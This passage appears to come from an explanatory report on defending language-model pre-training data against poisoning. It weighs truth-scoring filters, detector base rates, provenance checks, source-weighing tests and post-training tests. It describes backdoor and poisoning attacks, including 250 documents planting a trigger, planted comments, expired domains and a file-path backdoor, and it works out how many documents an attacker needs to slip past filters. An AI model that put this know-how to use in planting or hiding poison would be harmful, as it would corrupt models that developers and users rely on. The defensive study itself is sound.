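Garrod and colleagues tested the scorer on 50,000 new pairs for each of the six scores. On average it chose the same excerpt as GPT-4.1-mini 91.7 per cent of the time. This shows how well the scorer copies the larger model, but not how often either model chooses the true text. Nobody compared the scores with a set of known facts. The nearest thing to an outside check was a run on about 15,800 teaching materials from another collection, where the scores varied sensibly with the level of the material. The accuracy scores for preschool materials fell into two clusters, possibly because some of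 the materials were fairy tales.

The definition of accuracy covers correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. A careful forger can supply all of these except correctness. "The town was founded on 14 May 1782" is more precise than "the town dates from the late eighteenth century", even if someone invented the date. GPT-4.1-mini would probably mark down the false account of the seasons, but it is unclear how much of that knowledge the smaller scorer inherited. The scorer also divides a long page into pieces of 512 tokens and averages their scores, so one false paragraph has little effect on the page's score. The scorers are public, so anyone could test them on true and false versions of the same pages.

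Garrod and colleagues kept pages that scored above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure, which left 16 per cent of 322 million documents. A small model trained on a mixture containing these pages averaged 39.0 per cent on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1 per cent with ordinary FineWeb-Edu pages. By mistake, they also trained a model on pages chosen with a looser accuracy threshold and a stricter structure threshold, and it averaged 39.6 per cent. They trained only one model per mixture, so these gaps could be noise. But a developer who chose thresholds by benchmark results would have no reason, from these scores, to be strict about accuracy.

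Scoring the 322 million documents took about 2,300 hours on NVIDIA H200 processors. At that rate, the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication in Olmo 3 would take about 70,000 hours, which a large developer could afford. The lack of evidence that the score tracks truth is a bigger obstacle than the price.

### How much of the web is wrong

The value of a truth filter depends partly on how much false text there is to remove. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) includes a brief estimate based on questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto searched Common Crawl for documents containing keywords from the questions, then asked GPT-5 mini whether each document supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither. The table gives the average number of documents, apparently per question.

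| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least twelve to one, and Mohri and colleagues conclude that actively harmful content is fairly rare. That conclusion is reasonable for exam subjects, which many competent people write about, but unreliable for topics such as garden pumps or the history of a small town, where one determined writer could supply most of the text. The crawl also dates from before 2023, so it contains little machine-written text and nothing from Poison Fountain.

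Even here, 6 to 8 per cent of the documents that took a side in the three science subjects took the wrong one, presumably mostly by honest mistake. If errors are anywhere near that common elsewhere, a perfect truth filter would remove far more honest mistakes than poison, and a developer could not tell from its output that anyone had mounted an attack.

Mohri and colleagues also worked out when filtering helps, using a simplified picture in which a model answers a question by a weighted vote among similar training texts. Let *p* be the share of the vote for the right answer before filtering. Suppose the filter keeps a share *t* of the right texts and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Afterwards the right answer's share is

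*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/*t*).

A filter raises *p*, the share of right text, only if it keeps wrong text less often than right text, however strict it is. For example, a filter that keeps wrong text half as often as right text could raise *p* from 93 to 96 per cent on a well-covered subject. On a neglected subject, the same filter could raise *p* from 20 to 33 per cent, so most of the text would still be wrong. For an invented event, *p* is zero and stays there unless the filter removes every document about it.

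Most existing filters are probably much weaker than this. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept Poison Fountain's faulty code about 94 per cent as often as its sound code. If defective files are counted as the wrong texts, filtering at that ratio would raise the share of correct texts from 20 per cent to only 21.

### When filtering stops paying

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* mainly tests ordinary quality filters. Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, using filters that ranged from a simple English check to the full DataComp-LM pipeline, which kept 2.1 per cent of the sample. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version until further training stopped helping. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. From about 330 million parameters upwards, models trained for long enough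 on the unfiltered sample predicted three collections of cleaner text better than models trained on any filtered version.

Adding documents made of random strings did large models little harm, and adding web pages with their words in random order eventually helped, apparently because a scrambled page still shows which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and estimated how much compute it would take for the whole of Common Crawl, some 240 trillion tokens, to beat a version cleaned with rule-based filters. Their estimate was about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for current frontier pre-training. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The date when unfiltered data would win is very uncertain, because the estimate extends a trend across a 24,000-fold increase in data and the experiments included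 no post-training. Until then, they expect filtering to remain useful where compute is limited.

Developers who stopped filtering for quality would lose the protection filters give against clumsy poison. Mohri and colleagues measured average prediction, which can stay the same while a model learns a backdoor. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor were also mostly random tokens, but in each one the tokens followed the same trigger, which gave the model a pattern to learn. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France from enough sentences naming Copenhagen as the capital. In their account, wrong answers damage a model when they appear in text that otherwise resembles good data, as they do in well-written poison.

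### Filtering by what a model already believes

Another approach judges claims using a model's internal activations. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers broke passages into single claims and ran each through a 7-billion-parameter model. A probe, the same kind of small classifier that Slocum and colleagues used, then predicted from the activations whether the claim was correct. The researchers deleted the claims that failed, joined the rest and fine-tuned the model on the result.

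For one model, Mistral, about 30 per cent of the claims in its biographies were correct before fine-tuning. Training it on Wikipedia biographies raised this to 55 per cent, and removing the claims that failed the probe raised it to 67. Training Mistral on its own biographies, also filtered by the probe, gave the best result, 77 per cent. The answers became much shorter, falling from an average of 63 claims to about 10, but controls for length suggest that the gains did not come only from this.

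The method was meant to stop models inventing facts, and it does this by discouraging them from writing about things they don't know. That makes it poorly suited to pre-training, which is meant to teach a model things it doesn't know. For Llama 2, another of the models, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. A filter like that would keep out true biographies along with false ones.

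Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim is easiest to plant when the model already considers it fairly probable. A filter based on the model's beliefs would tend to accept those same claims, so it would work best against falsehoods that are already hard to plant. Running a language model over every claim on every page would also take much more compute than scoring each page once.

### Finding 250 documents in 300 million

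Suppose a dataset of 300 million documents, a little smaller than the one Garrod and colleagues scored, contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Poisoned | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 250 | 299,999,750 | 300,000,000 |
| Flagged | 225 | about 3,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |
| Kept | 25 | about 297,000,000 | about 297,000,000 |

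Only one flagged document in about 13,000 is poisoned. Checking the flagged documents at one a minute would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reader. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million.

A developer who only wants to get rid of the poison can delete every flagged document without reading it. This removes 1 per cent of the data, far less than other filters discard, and leaves 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. In the gibberish experiment, 100 were too few to work. The low precision that makes review hopeless is therefore tolerable for deletion, and the share of poison caught matters more. An attacker could still get 250 documents past the filter by publishing 2,500. If the detector caught only 39 per cent, the share of planted newspaper errors that GPT-5.4 found, about 410 would be enough.

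No published detector for false text comes close to the imagined one. Zhang and colleagues had language models annotate Poison Fountain's output, and even the best reached a kappa of only 0.57 against the human verdicts. If it called as many documents defective as the people did, it agreed with them on about 81 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent for calling everything defective. It would also have wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of the sound documents. At that rate a developer would delete 87 million of 300 million documents. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary pages, which look less suspicious than Poison Fountain's, but nobody has measured it.

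A detector that relies on a model's existing knowledge would tend to reject pages containing new findings, obscure local facts or correct minority views, and these pages often add the most to a training set.

Combining checks would help if their mistakes were independent. A second detector as good as the imagined one, applied to the 3 million flagged documents, would then leave about 30,000 to review and still catch about 200 of the 250. But two detectors that look at the same words will often make the same mistakes. Checks that use evidence from outside the text are more likely to make independent ones.

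An attacker also has to repeat the message across many pages, and checks on single pages miss this repetition. One guide praising a pump is unremarkable, but 250 guides on unrelated new sites that all give the same unsupported figure for its lifespan are suspicious as a group. Real product launches and news stories also produce bursts of similar pages, so a check for such groups would need to consider who published the pages and when.

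### Where the text came from and when it changed

Provenance covers where a document came from, who could edit it and when it changed. Graf and colleagues propose using all three against planted comments, but they haven't tested any of their proposals. A developer could handle comments separately from articles, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls and flag pages where new user-written text has appeared.

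Comparing crawls would flag every page with an active discussion, and most of these pages are harmless. It would be better to drop the new comments than the whole page. Olmo's deduplication keeps the newest copy of a page, including any later comments. Keeping the oldest copy would leave out later comments, but also later corrections.

How long a version has lasted is a particularly useful clue on Wikipedia, where editors remove most hoaxes quickly. A developer could use only versions of an article that had stood unchanged for, say, a week. This would defeat an attacker who edits an article just before Wikipedia publishes a copy of the site, but it would not catch the rare hoax that goes unnoticed for longer.

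Graf and colleagues suggest that website owners require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post and flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments in their sample, so changing its default settings could close many of them to anonymous posts at once, if owners adopted the new settings.

Provenance checks are weakest against an attacker who controls a reputable web address. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of either of two well-known image datasets by buying about $60 worth of expired domains. Those datasets are lists of links, so whoever owns an address controls what is later downloaded from it. Developers who store their own copies of text avoid that problem, but their lists of trusted sites still go out of date when a site changes hands. Developers can also block known bad sites, as TildeOpen's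 did with the Pravda network, but only after someone has identified them.

### How models weigh sources

Developers might be able to skip such checks if capable models learned which sources to believe. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined a related skill, how well finished models weigh documents they are given. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. The models had instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of failure rates across sources.

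| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is unreliable | over 99% | 37–71% | over 99% |
| Give the reliable source's answer when two conflict | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep the unreliable source's facts out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When asked, the models could say which sources were better, but they often used the bad ones anyway. Most did reasonably well when a good source contradicted a bad one, but almost all failed when they had only the bad source, as is normal for claims about obscure subjects. On pairs of real news articles, Gemini's failure rate was 24 per cent, against 9 per cent on comparable invented pairs. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder because reliable and unreliable news reads much alike. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

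The test concerns text in a model's context, not text it was trained on. But Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the weakness to pre-training, in which models learn from unlabelled documents and can tell sources apart mainly by style. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that crediting a false claim to famous experts made little difference to whether models adopted it. One remedy Ahdritz and Kleiman mention is to train with each document's web address attached, which other researchers have tried in small models. A planted comment would then carry the address of the site it was posted on, so the labels would need to distinguish a page's author from its visitors.

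The models rated sources correctly when asked directly, so a developer might do better to have a model grade sites before training than to expect it to discount unreliable ones afterwards.

### Filters for a known subject

Filtering by content works well when a developer knows what to look for. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from pre-training data, using a keyword list and then a classifier. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models had much less knowledge of the subject and were hard to teach it, even with extensive fine-tuning. The filtering did not measurably reduce their unrelated abilities.

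Their filter had a big advantage over one aimed at poison, because it could delete accurate and inaccurate pages alike. Poison can be about any subject, and a developer cannot delete every page about pumps, banks or local history to be safe. For a few subjects where false text would do the most harm, such as medicines, a developer could admit only pages from vetted sources.

Knowing the subject also makes the search far easier. If the 250 poisoned documents were among 300,000 on one subject, the imagined detector would flag about 3,200 documents, 225 of them poisoned. One person could read them all in under two weeks. A developer who had heard of a campaign on a particular subject could search this way, but most attackers would not announce their campaigns.

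### Testing the trained model

The remaining option is to look for the effect on the model instead of the documents. Graf and colleagues tested for their planted preferences by swapping the brand names in a sentence and comparing the probabilities a model gave to the two versions, using 20 unseen questions for each brand pair. This worked because they knew which brands to test and had a clean model of the same size for comparison. Without the clean model, a tester could not easily tell a planted preference for Boeing from one the model had picked up from ordinary aviation writing.

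Each test needs few questions when the effect is large. Detecting a 19-point shift from a known baseline, as in the largest model tested, before its instruction tuning, takes roughly 30 questions at the usual standard of two standard errors. Detecting the 2.6 points that remained after tuning takes about 1,500. The main difficulty is the number of things to test, since a tester would need a separate set of questions for every pair of rival products, every disputed event and every small town.

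Instruction tuning weakened the planted preferences but brought out Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, so a developer would have to test before and after tuning. To detect a backdoor, the tester must also happen to use the trigger or something close to it. The auditors in the Phantom Transfer experiment did worse on backdoored models for a similar reason.

A suspicious answer gives a developer something to search for. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, researchers used Infini-gram, a public search tool, to count how often the people and works in their tests appeared in an open training dataset. A developer could search its own data the same way for documents that mention a false claim, which is much easier than scanning 300 million documents for any claim that might be false. Such a search would miss text like the Phantom Transfer answers, which never mention the thing they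 promote.

Finding the documents after training doesn't undo their effect, and Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Further training on correct text might weaken a planted claim at much lower cost, but clean training did not reliably remove the effects in the earlier poisoning experiments. Testing a small model trained on the same data could reveal some problems before the expensive run. But these tests would miss problems that appear only in larger models, and the file-path backdoor was far weaker in the smallest model than in the largest.
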